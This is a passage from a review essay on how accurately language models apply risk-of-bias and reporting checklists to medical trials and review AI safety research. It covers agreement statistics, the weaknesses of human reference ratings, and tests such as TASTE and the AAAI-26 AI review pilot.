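To put the 50.7% in context, Rose and colleagues cite earlier estimates that human reviewers agree with each other 16% to 81% of the time. The 16% seems to be a mistake. In one of the two sources, *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four raters apply RoB 2 to 70 trials. Agreement on the overall rating was 0.16, but that is a kappa for more than two raters, not a percentage of trials. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.22, only slightly better than that of the humans, who were also using a newer and harder tool.

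The other source, *Inter-review agreement of risk-of-bias judgments varied in Cochrane reviews* (Könsgen, Barcot and colleagues, 2020), reports both raw agreement and kappa for ratings of the same trials in different Cochrane reviews about tobacco. Raw agreement ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the domain, and kappa from 0.15 to 0.63 where the team could calculate it. GPT-4o's raw agreement was therefore towards the lower end of the human range.

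*Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials* (Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2019) compares assessments of 1,604 trials that appeared in more than one Cochrane review. Agreement on risk of bias ranged from 57% for missing outcome data to 81% for how the researchers had generated the random sequence. Two members of the team then went through about half of the trials to find out why the reviews disagreed. Sometimes one review had extra information, usually because its reviewers had written to the people who ran the trial. In 65% to 90% of cases, depending on the domain, both sets of reviewers had the same information but interpreted it differently. For example, many papers described a trial only as "randomised", which some reviewers accepted and others did not.

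Disagreements also differ in how serious they are. For random sequence generation, only 3% of disagreements were between low and high ratings, and most were between low and unclear. For missing data, 33% were between low and high.

In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had a panel rate 50 trials with RoB 2 without seeing the published ratings. The panel's overall ratings matched the published ones on 54% of trials, with a kappa of 0.36. Panel members agreed with each other 70% of the time before they settled their differences. AI safety studies are unlikely to be easier to rate consistently, given that the experts who reviewed benchmarks for Bean and colleagues had an average kappa of 0.524.

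Errors in the human ratings limit how well any model can score. If 10 of 100 studies are flawed, a perfect model flags exactly those 10. If the human reviewers are only as good as Model B, they flag 12 studies, of which 6 are flawed. Measured against their ratings, the perfect model has a kappa of 0.49 and a sensitivity of 50%. This is the calculation for Model B with the roles swapped, and the score alone doesn't show whether the model or the reviewers made the errors. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) raises this objection to a test in which Anthropic's Claude 2 had a kappa of 0.22 against Cochrane ratings.

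### One model scored against two sets of reviewers

Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, used more than one reference standard. They took 46 trials from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 2. Three experienced reviewers trained together for a week, rated every trial independently and agreed on a final rating. The team refined its prompt on six trials and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on the other 40. The model rated each of those 40 trials twice.

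Huang's three reviewers often disagreed with the published Cochrane ratings. They gave the same rating on 80% of the trials for randomisation, 77.5% for selection of the reported result and 67.5% for measurement of the outcome. Some Cochrane reviewers had trusted a team's reputation. One assumed that an undescribed procedure was sound because an experienced investigator and trial network had run the trial. The two groups also disagreed about patients who knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms. Some Cochrane reviewers saw little problem with this if the staff collecting the answers did not know the treatment, but Huang's reviewers still considered it a problem.

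The same answers from Claude agreed more with the three reviewers than with Cochrane, averaging 74.2% and 65.2% across the domains. The gap was 20 points for selection of the reported result, where agreement was 93.8% with the reviewers and 73.8% with Cochrane.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean greater accuracy. The three reviewers, like the model, read only the main text of each paper, which makes the comparison fairer. But the team had also adjusted the prompt until the model's answers on six trials satisfactorily matched those reviewers' ratings, so part of the gap may come from fitting the model to how they read papers.

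Two sets of human ratings make it possible to check whether the model did as well as a second human team. It did on measurement of the outcome, where Claude and the three reviewers each matched Cochrane on 67.5% of the trials. It did worse on the overall rating for trials judged by the effect of being assigned to a treatment, where the reviewers matched Cochrane 85% of the time and Claude 57.5%. Noise in the Cochrane ratings cannot explain a gap that large.

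The overall ratings also show why a test should include a baseline that gives every trial the same rating. In 20 of the trials, the question was the effect of actually following the treatment, and both Cochrane and the three reviewers rated all 20 at high risk. Always answering "high" would have scored 100%, while Claude scored 70%. In the other 20, always answering "some concerns" would have matched Cochrane on 60% and the three reviewers on 75%, compared with 57.5% and 65% for Claude. Claude did better when the researchers applied RoB 2's algorithm themselves to its answers to the signalling questions, which raised its score on the 20 high-risk trials from 70% to 90%.

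### When the human consensus may be wrong

All these tests count a model as wrong when it differs from the agreed human rating. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (*Agreement Is Not Quality*, 2026) checked that assumption in a different field. Three trained people and five models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5) labelled 2,560 messages that school educators had sent to an AI teaching tool, using 72 labels such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning".

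The team first measured agreement in the usual way, dividing the number of labels that both raters gave a message by the number that at least one of them gave. This ignores the many labels that neither rater used, so a rater cannot score well just by leaving labels out. By this measure, Model A would get 0 and Model B 0.38. Pairs of people averaged 0.52, while pairs of one person and one model averaged 0.30. These scores would usually be read as showing that the models were clearly worse.

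An education researcher who had taken no part in the labelling compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing their source. In 555 pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The expert had a preference in 515 of these, choosing the person's labels 51.5% of the time and the model's 48.5%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results varied widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of their comparisons, which is suggestive but not statistically significant, but preferred GPT-4o in only 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.3%.

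Low agreement with people meant that the model was worse on some labels and better on others. The human coders agreed with each other fairly well (0.48) on when to apply a label for teaching English skills. But when only the model or only a human had applied it, the expert endorsed the model's use 61% of the time and the human's 30%, which suggests that the coders shared an overly narrow reading of the label. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of human uses and 27% of model uses.

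The evidence is limited because a single expert made all the judgements, and another might have sided with the coders. Half of the labels also had 18 or fewer contested pairs. Liu and colleagues therefore present the results as proof that agreement and quality can differ, not that human coding is generally wrong.

These percentages should not be applied to study appraisal. Labelling the topic of a teacher's message takes seconds and requires only the message, while rating a trial with RoB 2 took Huang and colleagues' reviewers about half an hour and depended on details that papers often leave out. Researchers can also check appraisals in ways they can't check labels, by planting a known error in a paper or seeing whether a result holds up when someone repeats the experiment.

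The general argument still applies, because appraisers can share habits too. If reviewers tend to trust well-known teams, a model that points out a missing description in one of those teams' studies will get a lower agreement score. AI safety is a small field where many experts know each other's work, so a panel drawn from it could easily have this bias. A second panel with the same background might have it too, so agreement between the panels would not rule it out.

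### What a good test needs

A test for AI safety studies should start with at least two experts appraising each study separately, without seeing each other's ratings or the model's. The researchers should report how often the experts agreed before discussion, as the benchmark for the model. The person operating the model should not know the human ratings either, a precaution that Rose and colleagues did not take. Sahu adds that people and model should work from the same documents. Where the model and the experts still disagree, another expert could compare the two judgements without knowing which is the model's, as in the test with educators' messages. Limiting each judgement to short answers and quoted passages would make this easier to hide, because a model's prose may give it away.

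The test also needs enough flawed studies. Gandhi and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.46 for OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3, but their panel had rated only 11 trials at high risk, and the model caught five. With numbers that small, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. Estimating a sensitivity of 60% to within ten points takes about 92 flawed studies. Finding that many means appraising more than 900 studies if one in ten is flawed, or about 250 if flaws are as common as in the review by Dantas and colleagues, where 12 of the 32 rated studies were at high risk of bias. Researchers can save work by including more flawed studies, but the raw agreement and kappa will then describe their test set and not the wider literature. They also need to include subtle flaws, since a test with only obvious ones would make the model look better than it is.

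A model can rate the same study differently from one run to the next. When Rose and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the same trials again in new chats, it gave the same overall rating for 74.7% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated its ratings 85.2% of the time on average, but less than 70% of the time for the overall rating for assignment. A single run could show unusually high or low agreement with human appraisers, so the researchers should report the spread over several runs, along with the model's exact version and the dates of the test. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, since Model A would give the same answers every time.

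Finally, the model should not have access to anyone else's appraisal of the papers, whether through its training data or the web. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have been trained on the Cochrane reviews it was scored against and could have memorized some of the ratings. Gandhi and colleagues left web access on so that the model could look up trial registrations, but it could in principle also have found the published reviews. Much criticism of AI safety papers is public, in forum posts and open peer reviews, so the test should use papers published after the model's training data ends, without web access. The experts' ratings have to stay private until the test is over. Once published, they may end up in the training data of later models, which will then need to be tested on new papers.

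## How models perform with risk-of-bias and reporting checklists

Researchers have tested several generations of models on medical studies. Models improved greatly at most tasks between OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and o3 (2025), but their agreement with people on RoB 2 did not improve. Tests of later models have used other assessment tools. The teams also chose different trials and reference standards, so small differences between results mean little. The mistakes are more useful because several recur across tests.

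### The first tests, on models from 2023 and 2024

The earliest results looked very good. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2024) tested ChatGPT and Claude on 30 trials between August and October 2023 and scored their answers against three experts' ratings. ChatGPT was right 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%. ChatGPT took an average of 77 seconds per trial and Claude 53.

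Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, point out that this test was fairly easy. It used a modified form of Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1, with only two possible ratings, low and high. The trials came from only three systematic reviews, and the researchers who ran the test did not say which model versions they had used.

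In February 2024, Eisele-Metzger's team gave Claude 2 a harder task. It had to rate 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had already rated with RoB 2, using each trial's paper and a summary of its protocol or registration if there was one. The team ran every prompt three times and kept the most common answer. Claude 2 matched Cochrane's overall rating on 41% of the trials. Claude 3 Opus, released a few days after the main test, matched it on 45%. With a short prompt that gave little guidance, Claude 2 matched it on 47%, slightly more than with the long prompt that the team had built from the official manual.

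Claude 2 was lenient. In 18 cases, Claude and Cochrane gave a domain opposite ratings of low and high risk of bias, and Claude gave the low rating in 16 of them. After rereading the trial reports, the team agreed with Cochrane in six cases and with Claude in none, and thought the other 12 should be rated "some concerns". Claude followed the tool's rule for combining domain ratings in all but two of the 100 trials, so the problem was in the domain ratings themselves.

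OpenAI's models of the same period did little better. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, reports that Pitre and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Cochrane reviewers on 157 trials. Kuitunen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 100 trials from leading journals and later on 61 trials in newborns. Agreement was no more than weak except on the newborn trials.

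Rose and colleagues used RoB 1 and gave GPT-4o only the methods section of each paper. Agreement was 50.7% on the overall rating and 78.7% (kappa 0.54) on the randomisation process alone. Papers usually describe randomisation in the methods section and in fairly standard words. Other kinds of bias depend on later events, such as patients dropping out, which a methods section often doesn't report.

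### Models from 2025 on randomised trials

By early 2025, teams could test reasoning models, which work through a problem in written steps before they answer. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) registered their plan in advance and tested OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek v3, Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok 3 between March and May 2025. They used 100 trials that Cochrane reviewers had rated with RoB 1 and 100 that reviewers had rated with RoB 2 for meta-analyses in leading medical journals.

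Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on RoB 1 and from 0.06 to 0.13 on RoB 2. All four confidence intervals for RoB 2 included zero, so the models may have done no better than chance on that tool. DeepSeek v3, which is not a reasoning model, did about as well as o3.

The models also differed widely in which trials they flagged as high risk. Nyrhi and colleagues' published rates imply that the human reviewers had rated 20 of the 100 RoB 2 trials at high risk. OpenAI's o3 flagged 11 of these and 18 of the other 80, while Gemini flagged one of the 20 and one of the 80. Yet Gemini had the best AC2, at 0.45 against 0.17 for o3. AC2 is a version of Gwet's AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, and as with AC1, a rater can score well on it by seldom flagging anything.

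Gandhi and colleagues tested o3 in April and May 2025 and compared its ratings with those of their own panel and those published by the original reviewers. Across the five domains and the overall rating, the median kappa was 0.33 with the panel and 0.14 with the original reviewers. The model rated 17 of the 50 trials at high risk, compared with 11 for the panel and six for the original reviewers. The panel agreed with five of the model's 17 high ratings, or 29%. If the model had picked 17 trials at random, the panel would have agreed with about 22%.

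In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (September 2026), Lai, Lin and Liu tested an older, smaller model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning effort. They ran it twice on 29 trials from Cochrane reviews between late December 2024 and February 2025. They merged the "some concerns" and "high" ratings into one category, so the model only had to detect whether there was a problem. It matched Cochrane on 73.1% of the domain ratings in the first run and 75.9% in the second.

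Cochrane's reviewers had rated 114 of the 145 domains low, so a model that always answered "low" would have matched them 78.6% of the time. The same counts give a kappa of 0.32 for the first run and 0.34 for the second, so the model had some ability to tell the trials apart, but much less than "73.1%" suggests. Lai's team had revised the prompt until the model consistently gave the expert answers on three pilot trials, and they acknowledge that this success did not fully carry over to new trials.

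RoB 2 is hard for people to use too, so in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT, which has six core items. In late May 2025 they tested GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 against the consensus of three medical students. Agreement, measured by AC2, ranged from 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.69 for Gemini. The test covered only nine trials, or 54 judgements, and a model still earned 0.83 of a point for choosing "probably low" when the students had chosen "definitely low". The most promising result is probably the students' own agreement before they conferred, a kappa of 0.49, which is high for this kind of work. But Vidor and colleagues note that raters who agree more are not necessarily better at finding bias.

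The table lists the kappas for the overall RoB 2 rating, roughly in order of model generation.

| Model | Trials | Source of the human ratings | Kappa | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 157 | Cochrane reviews | 0.16 | Pitre and colleagues, in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* |
| Claude 2 | 100 | Cochrane reviews | 0.22 | Eisele-Metzger and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Opus | the same 100 | Cochrane reviews | 0.19 | Eisele-Metzger and colleagues |
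| GPT-4o | 100 | Human reviewers | 0.24 | Kuitunen and colleagues, in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* |
| GPT-4o | 61, newborns | Human reviewers | 0.43 | Kuitunen and colleagues, in *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 100 | Meta-analyses in leading journals | 0.13 | Nyrhi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek v3 | the same 100 | Meta-analyses in leading journals | 0.12 | Nyrhi and colleagues |
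| Grok 3 | the same 100 | Meta-analyses in leading journals | 0.09 | Nyrhi and colleagues |
| o3 | the same 100 | Meta-analyses in leading journals | 0.06 | Nyrhi and colleagues |
| o3 | 50 | Published meta-analyses | 0.14 | Gandhi and colleagues |
| o3 | the same 50 | The team's own panel | 0.23 | Gandhi and colleagues |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because Eisele-Metzger's and Gandhi's teams used a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and Nyrhi's did not. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, so several of the models fall within the human range. Human ratings this noisy can't be used to tell a fairly good model from an excellent one.

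### Newer models and studies without random assignment

Much research in environmental health cannot assign people at random, because researchers may not deliberately expose them to a pollutant. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (Adam, Agai and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 128 non-randomized studies of PFAS, a group of persistent industrial chemicals. The models were the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 3, which was tested in January 2026. They assessed risk of bias with the Navigation Guide, which has four ratings from "low" to "high".

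Two experienced reviewers first rated every study and marked the passages they had relied on. The models received these passages and the reviewers' instructions, so they did not have to find the evidence themselves. GPT-5 mini exactly matched the human consensus rating 64.5% of the time, and Gemini 3 matched it 50.7% of the time. If "low" and "probably low" count as a match, and likewise "high" and "probably high", agreement rises to 91.9% for GPT-5 mini and 95.6% for Gemini 3.

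The human consensus was "low" for 924 of 1,007 ratings, so always answering "low" would have given 91.8% exact matches and 97.5% on the looser measure. Both models did worse. On the 25 ratings of "probably high", GPT-5 mini answered "probably high" or "high" 15 times. The reviewers never chose "high", so the test cannot show how well either model recognises a serious flaw.

When Adam and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the whole paper and let it choose its own passages, exact agreement rose to 74.4%. They consider the two results similar. Alternatively, extracts may leave out context, and the model may then mark the study down for the missing details.

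A team including Wang, Murad and Rajjo ran what seems to be the most recent comparison, on 171 non-randomised studies of treatments. It used ROBINS-I, the counterpart of RoB 2 for such studies. Adam's team identify the models as GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model rated every study twice. The test should have favoured the models, because the researchers included only studies on which two human teams had already agreed and scored a model only where its two ratings matched.

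Gemini agreed with people most often on the overall rating, at 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for GPT. Claude's agreement ranged from 14.4% to 68.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that models used without adaptation cannot reliably do ROBINS-I assessments. *Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, an earlier study by Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, tested GPT-4 with the same tool. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues report that GPT-4's kappa for the overall rating in that study was 0.13.

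Models have done better on observational studies with a simpler instrument. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and Zhao, 2025) used the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale. Gandhi's team describes the models' performance as high and attributes it to explicit criteria. There seem to be no published results on any of these tools for later models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so today's best models may do better than the figures here.

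### Stated facts and omissions

Reporting checklists ought to be easier to apply than risk-of-bias tools, because they ask only whether a paper contains certain information. CONSORT is the standard checklist for randomised trials. He, Bian and colleagues (2025) applied its 37 items to 150 trials in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*. Two trained methodologists judged each paper, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. About 70% of the items were adequately reported, 15% were not, and the remaining 15% did not apply to the trial.

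The team then tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They scored each type of answer with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the cases and is usually right when it reports one. On adequately reported items, the best models had an F1 of about 0.88. On items that were missing or inadequate, GPT-5 mini had the highest F1, at 0.385, and GPT-4o scored 0.166.

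The models often confused "not reported" with "not applicable". When a paper did not mention an interim analysis, an early look at the data that can lead researchers to stop a trial, the models often answered that the item did not apply. The methodologists counted the omission as a reporting failure, because readers need to know whether there was one.

Many models also mistakenly cited a description of how researchers had produced a random sequence as proof that they had concealed the allocation. These are separate safeguards, because a recruiting doctor who can read a random list in advance can still steer sicker patients into one group.

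Part of the leniency may have come from the test's design. He and colleagues told the models to list only the items that were inadequate or not applicable, and counted everything else as adequately reported, including any items a model overlooked. Prompting the models to give an answer and a quotation for every item might have produced different results.

*Set-up, validation, evaluation, and cost-benefit analysis of an AI-assisted assessment*, by Kniffert, Kathoefer and colleagues, found the same tendency in a test on life-science papers. The test covered ten responsible research practices, such as randomising and blinding. The best model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024, matched the agreed human rating 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a single human reviewer. But its accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the practice, and it made more mistakes when a paper did not report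 the practice.

Kniffert and colleagues refined their prompts on 37 papers and validated them on only 15 others. Reviewers on the website PREreview suspected that one figure combined the two sets, which would overstate the model's performance. Even if the 90% is correct, it depends on how often the practices appeared. A model that tends to answer "yes" will do well on a practice that most papers report and badly on one that most papers lack.

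Omissions are hard to identify because a reader has to go through the whole paper and know what ought to be there, whereas one passage is enough to confirm that something is reported. He and colleagues suggest that the models work from what a text contains and have a weak grasp of what the standard requires. A model's "no" is also harder for a person to check than a "yes", because there is no sentence the model can quote to support it.

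### Why some models are too strict and others too lenient

Later tests found the opposite mistake. GPT-5 mini was stricter than the reviewers in 32.6% of the environmental ratings and more lenient in only 2.9%. In about 40% of the disagreements, the model marked a study down for missing information, while the reviewers seemed to assume that the study had used acceptable methods. The model rated studies slightly worse than the reviewers did on selective reporting 54 times, 52 of them because the paper did not mention a plan written in advance.

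Missing information can make a model's ratings more lenient or more strict. Claude 2 tended to treat allocation as concealed when a paper didn't describe it. In Lai's test, o3-mini tended to rate such papers "some concerns" unless they contained a term like "allocation concealment". The Cochrane reviewers accepted "centralized randomization" as a sign of concealment, since a central office that assigns patients keeps the list away from the doctors.

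The choice of model matters, since Gemini and o3 flagged very different numbers of trials in the same test. The task matters too, since GPT-5 mini was far too strict on the Navigation Guide but missed many omissions in the CONSORT test. The instructions may also matter. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge strictly on the reported information and not to speculate, while a human expert often fills a gap with knowledge of how such trials usually work. o3 rated seven trials at high risk that the original reviewers had rated low, and rated none low that they had rated high. For one 2020 trial, it rated four of the five domains at high risk, although both groups of humans had rated all five low.

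A strict rating can be correct. In the environmental study, a subject expert re-examined the 85 cases in which GPT-5 mini and the reviewers gave opposing ratings. The expert sided with the reviewers in 40 cases, sided with the model in 26, and chose a rating in between in 19. The expert knew which judgement was the model's, which could have influenced the result in either direction. By contrast, none of Claude 2's 18 most serious disagreements with Cochrane was decided in the model's favour, so a disagreement with a newer model may be more worth investigating.

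Sometimes the missing information is in another document, such as the trial protocol. Nyrhi and colleagues asked four models to retrieve protocols, and all four failed, even when they had correctly identified the registration number. The team used the ordinary chat interfaces with no extra features switched on, so the models may have been unable to search. To test how much the missing protocols mattered, they used the human rating of selective reporting wherever a protocol was unavailable and recalculated the overall ratings. o3 had been too strict in the other domains as well, and its overall kappa stayed at about 0.05.

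Reading errors explain only part of the disagreement. Lai and colleagues examined 74 domain ratings on which o3-mini and Cochrane reviewers differed. In 19, the two had drawn different facts from the paper. In the other 55, they had the same facts but judged them differently. The model's explanations often relied on whether a particular keyword was present. Adam and colleagues warn that a model's written justification may not show how it reached a rating, so keyword reliance is a plausible but unproven reason for the differing judgments.

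### Repeated runs that agree on a wrong answer

A model can rate studies consistently and still disagree with human reviewers. In the ROBINS-I test, Claude's two runs agreed on 79.5% to 98.0% of ratings, depending on the domain, but its ratings were far from the human reviewers'. In Lai's test, o3-mini's two runs agreed closely on the randomisation process (kappa 0.86), but each matched Cochrane on only 62.1% of the trials. This was the lowest accuracy of any domain, because the model applied the same unsuitable rule each time.

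Taking a majority vote over several runs does little good. Adam and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini five times on each rating. The majority vote was right 64% of the time, about the same as a single run. It would have been right about 76% of the time if the runs had made their mistakes independently. In 22% of cases, none of the five runs gave the human answer. Repeated runs can show which ratings the model is inconsistent on, but they can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

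Agreement with human reviewers is an imperfect measure of whether a model's ratings are correct. A Cochrane review in Lai's sample contained a typing error that affected three ratings of one trial. In one run, the model happened to match one of the wrong ratings and was scored as correct, so its accuracy in that domain fell when the team corrected the reference. After the test, a journal retracted one of the 29 trials. The model and the Cochrane reviewers had agreed on nine of the ten domain ratings for that trial, since both judged the methods as the paper described them.

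### What carries over to AI safety studies

AI safety studies usually leave out some information, as Reuel and colleagues found for benchmark results. A model that treats every gap as a flaw would rate almost all of those results poorly, while one that assumes the missing details are fine would pass almost all of them. Neither set of ratings would help a reader decide which results to trust. The medical tests suggest that a reader could get either outcome depending on the model and the wording of the prompt, and might not realise that a different choice would have reversed it.

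Suppose a red-teaming paper uses a language model to judge which answers are harmful and doesn't mention whether people checked any of the judge's decisions. A lenient model assessing the paper might see that the judge scored well on an earlier benchmark and report that the researchers had validated it, much as models mistook a random sequence for concealed allocation. A strict model might rate the measurement at high risk of bias. A correct answer would be that the paper doesn't report whether people checked the judge's decisions, and that the earlier benchmark may not resemble the requests in this study.

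Dependence on keywords is likely to be a bigger problem for AI safety studies than for medical ones. Clinical researchers have used the term "allocation concealment" for decades, and reporting guidelines encourage it. Safety researchers have no such shared vocabulary, so one team might write "autograder" where another writes "judge model" or "classifier", and a paper could describe human checking as "spot checks" or "annotation" without using the word "validation". A checklist should therefore describe what to look for and give several ways a paper might express it.

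Safety researchers also put many details outside the main paper, in an appendix, a code repository or a system card. Nyrhi's test suggests that a model may know such a document exists and still judge the study without it. The person running the appraisal should supply the documents and record which ones the model received, so that "not reported" means missing from those files, not from everything the team has published.

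It is harder to say whether models would do better or worse overall on AI safety papers than on medical ones, and risk-of-bias tests in medicine can't settle it. Models have probably seen a great deal of Cochrane guidance and many published ratings in their training data. AI safety has no comparable body of appraisals, which suggests worse performance. On the other hand, recent models know a lot about machine learning and can read code, which could help them notice benchmark flaws that medical checklists don't cover.

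The signalling questions in RoB 2 allow the answer "no information", which separates a practice that the researchers did not follow from one they did not describe. A form for AI safety studies needs this option and a separate "not applicable", with an example of each, because models confuse the two. For instance, the answer to "How many people rated the answers?" is "not applicable" if a program checks for an exact match, but "no information" if the paper mentions human raters and gives no number. In the second case, a reviewer can ask the researchers for the number.

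## How models perform when they review AI and AI safety papers

Unlike a model working through a checklist, a peer reviewer gets only broad headings, such as soundness and significance, and has to decide which problems in a paper matter. Tests of models as peer reviewers are therefore closer to what a reader of AI safety research needs, but almost all of them use papers on other subjects. As of 6 December 2026, there seems to be no such test on finished AI safety studies. The closest is a test on proposals for studies that nobody had yet carried out.

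### Choosing between AI safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models and experienced safety researchers prefer the same proposals. The team started with 93 project proposals from an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team settled on 45 questions, including some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer these questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal received scores from four of them, who rated it first alone and then again after discussing it with a partner.

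The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other discussion pair had the same preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68%, counting only preferences that the first researcher felt strongly confident about. Recordings of the discussions showed that in 23% of disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and in 17% one of them had misread the proposal.

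For the final test, the team kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one at least two points above the other. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), picked it 60% of the time. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored within the range that guessing could produce.

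Two tendencies account for some of the failures. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the proposals in a pair, the models' probabilities changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to concentrate on this. Fable 5 chose the researchers' winner in 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% comes from the same runs, it chose their winner in only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question, which is worse than guessing.

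Scores also depended on the instructions and the reasoning setting. Fable 5 scored 46% without the researchers' scoring guide and 60% with it, but only 48% with the guide at a low reasoning setting. Someone who pastes two proposals into a chatbot and asks which is better may get little more than a guess.

The test is small, with 92 pairs drawn from only 50 proposals, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. One model wrote all the proposals. Proposals have no results, so the researchers were judging whether a project was worth doing, which is a different task from appraising a finished study. A model could do poorly on this test and still notice that a study lacks a control group.

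### Scores for AI safety papers and policies

People already use models to sort the AI safety literature. A former quantitative trader who was new to the field built a public database of nearly 4,000 AI safety papers published since 2020, with summaries by Claude. The project began with about 350 papers from Claude's searches and existing lists. The trader then collected about 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, and Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classified as AI safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the reading, and the more expensive Opus 4.6 did the rest.

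The trader acknowledges that this method favours work that cites the starting papers and leaves out most blog posts. Claude also scored each paper for novelty, applicability and the computing power it needs. The trader advises readers not to rely much on these scores, since they show only what Claude considers novel or applicable, and has not compared them with expert ratings. A paper's score may also depend on which of the two models read it. None of the scores measures soundness. The database is still useful for finding papers and datasets on a topic, where an inaccurate score does little harm.

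*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), by researchers at the Japan AI Safety Institute, compares models' scores with those of AI safety experts, but for policy documents rather than papers. Five open-weight models, including Mistral Large 3 and gpt-oss-120b, compared the British AI safety institute's research agenda with each of nine other documents. They scored the similarity of each pair under 15 headings, such as red-teaming and data quality, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical). Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs in the same way.

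The models' scores differed from the researchers' by 1 to 2 points on average, while the researchers' published scores differ from one another by about 0.8 points. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which gave the models no detailed guide to the scale and no scored examples. The researchers also worked from summaries that models had written, which may have made their answers more alike. The size of the gap depended more on the model than on the researcher. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models and having people check the results.

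These scores measure how similar two policies are, not how good they are. The comparison shows that models and experts use a numerical scale differently, even on a task that the experts found fairly clear.

### Small errors and whole papers

The founders of the planned Alignment journal, who have to decide how much reviewing to give to models, think that models are good at finding mistakes an expert can check quickly but still limited on questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. Their examples of such mistakes include factual errors, faulty mathematics, unreliable inferences and the neglect of standard counterarguments. A mistake is quick to check if someone could quote a paragraph or two, point out what is wrong and have an editor confidently agree. Most omissions would fail this test because there is nothing to quote, and models also tended to miss omissions when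 they used reporting checklists.

The journal therefore plans to have a model look for checkable problems before an editor sends a submission to reviewers. At first, the model would only inform the editor. If the system proves accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers with an explanation. Authors could then resubmit after confirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems. Reviewers would see an AI report only after submitting their own, so that it does not influence their first opinion.

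*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of AI reviewing, a pilot at the AAAI-26 conference. Each of the 22,977 papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers.

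In an optional survey, authors and committee members rated individual reviews on nine criteria, using a scale from −2 to +2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 were about human reviews. The AI reviews had higher average ratings on six criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent had not considered (by 0.61) and suggesting improvements to the research design (by 0.49). Respondents also rated the AI reviews as more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points) and to contain technical errors (by 0.22).

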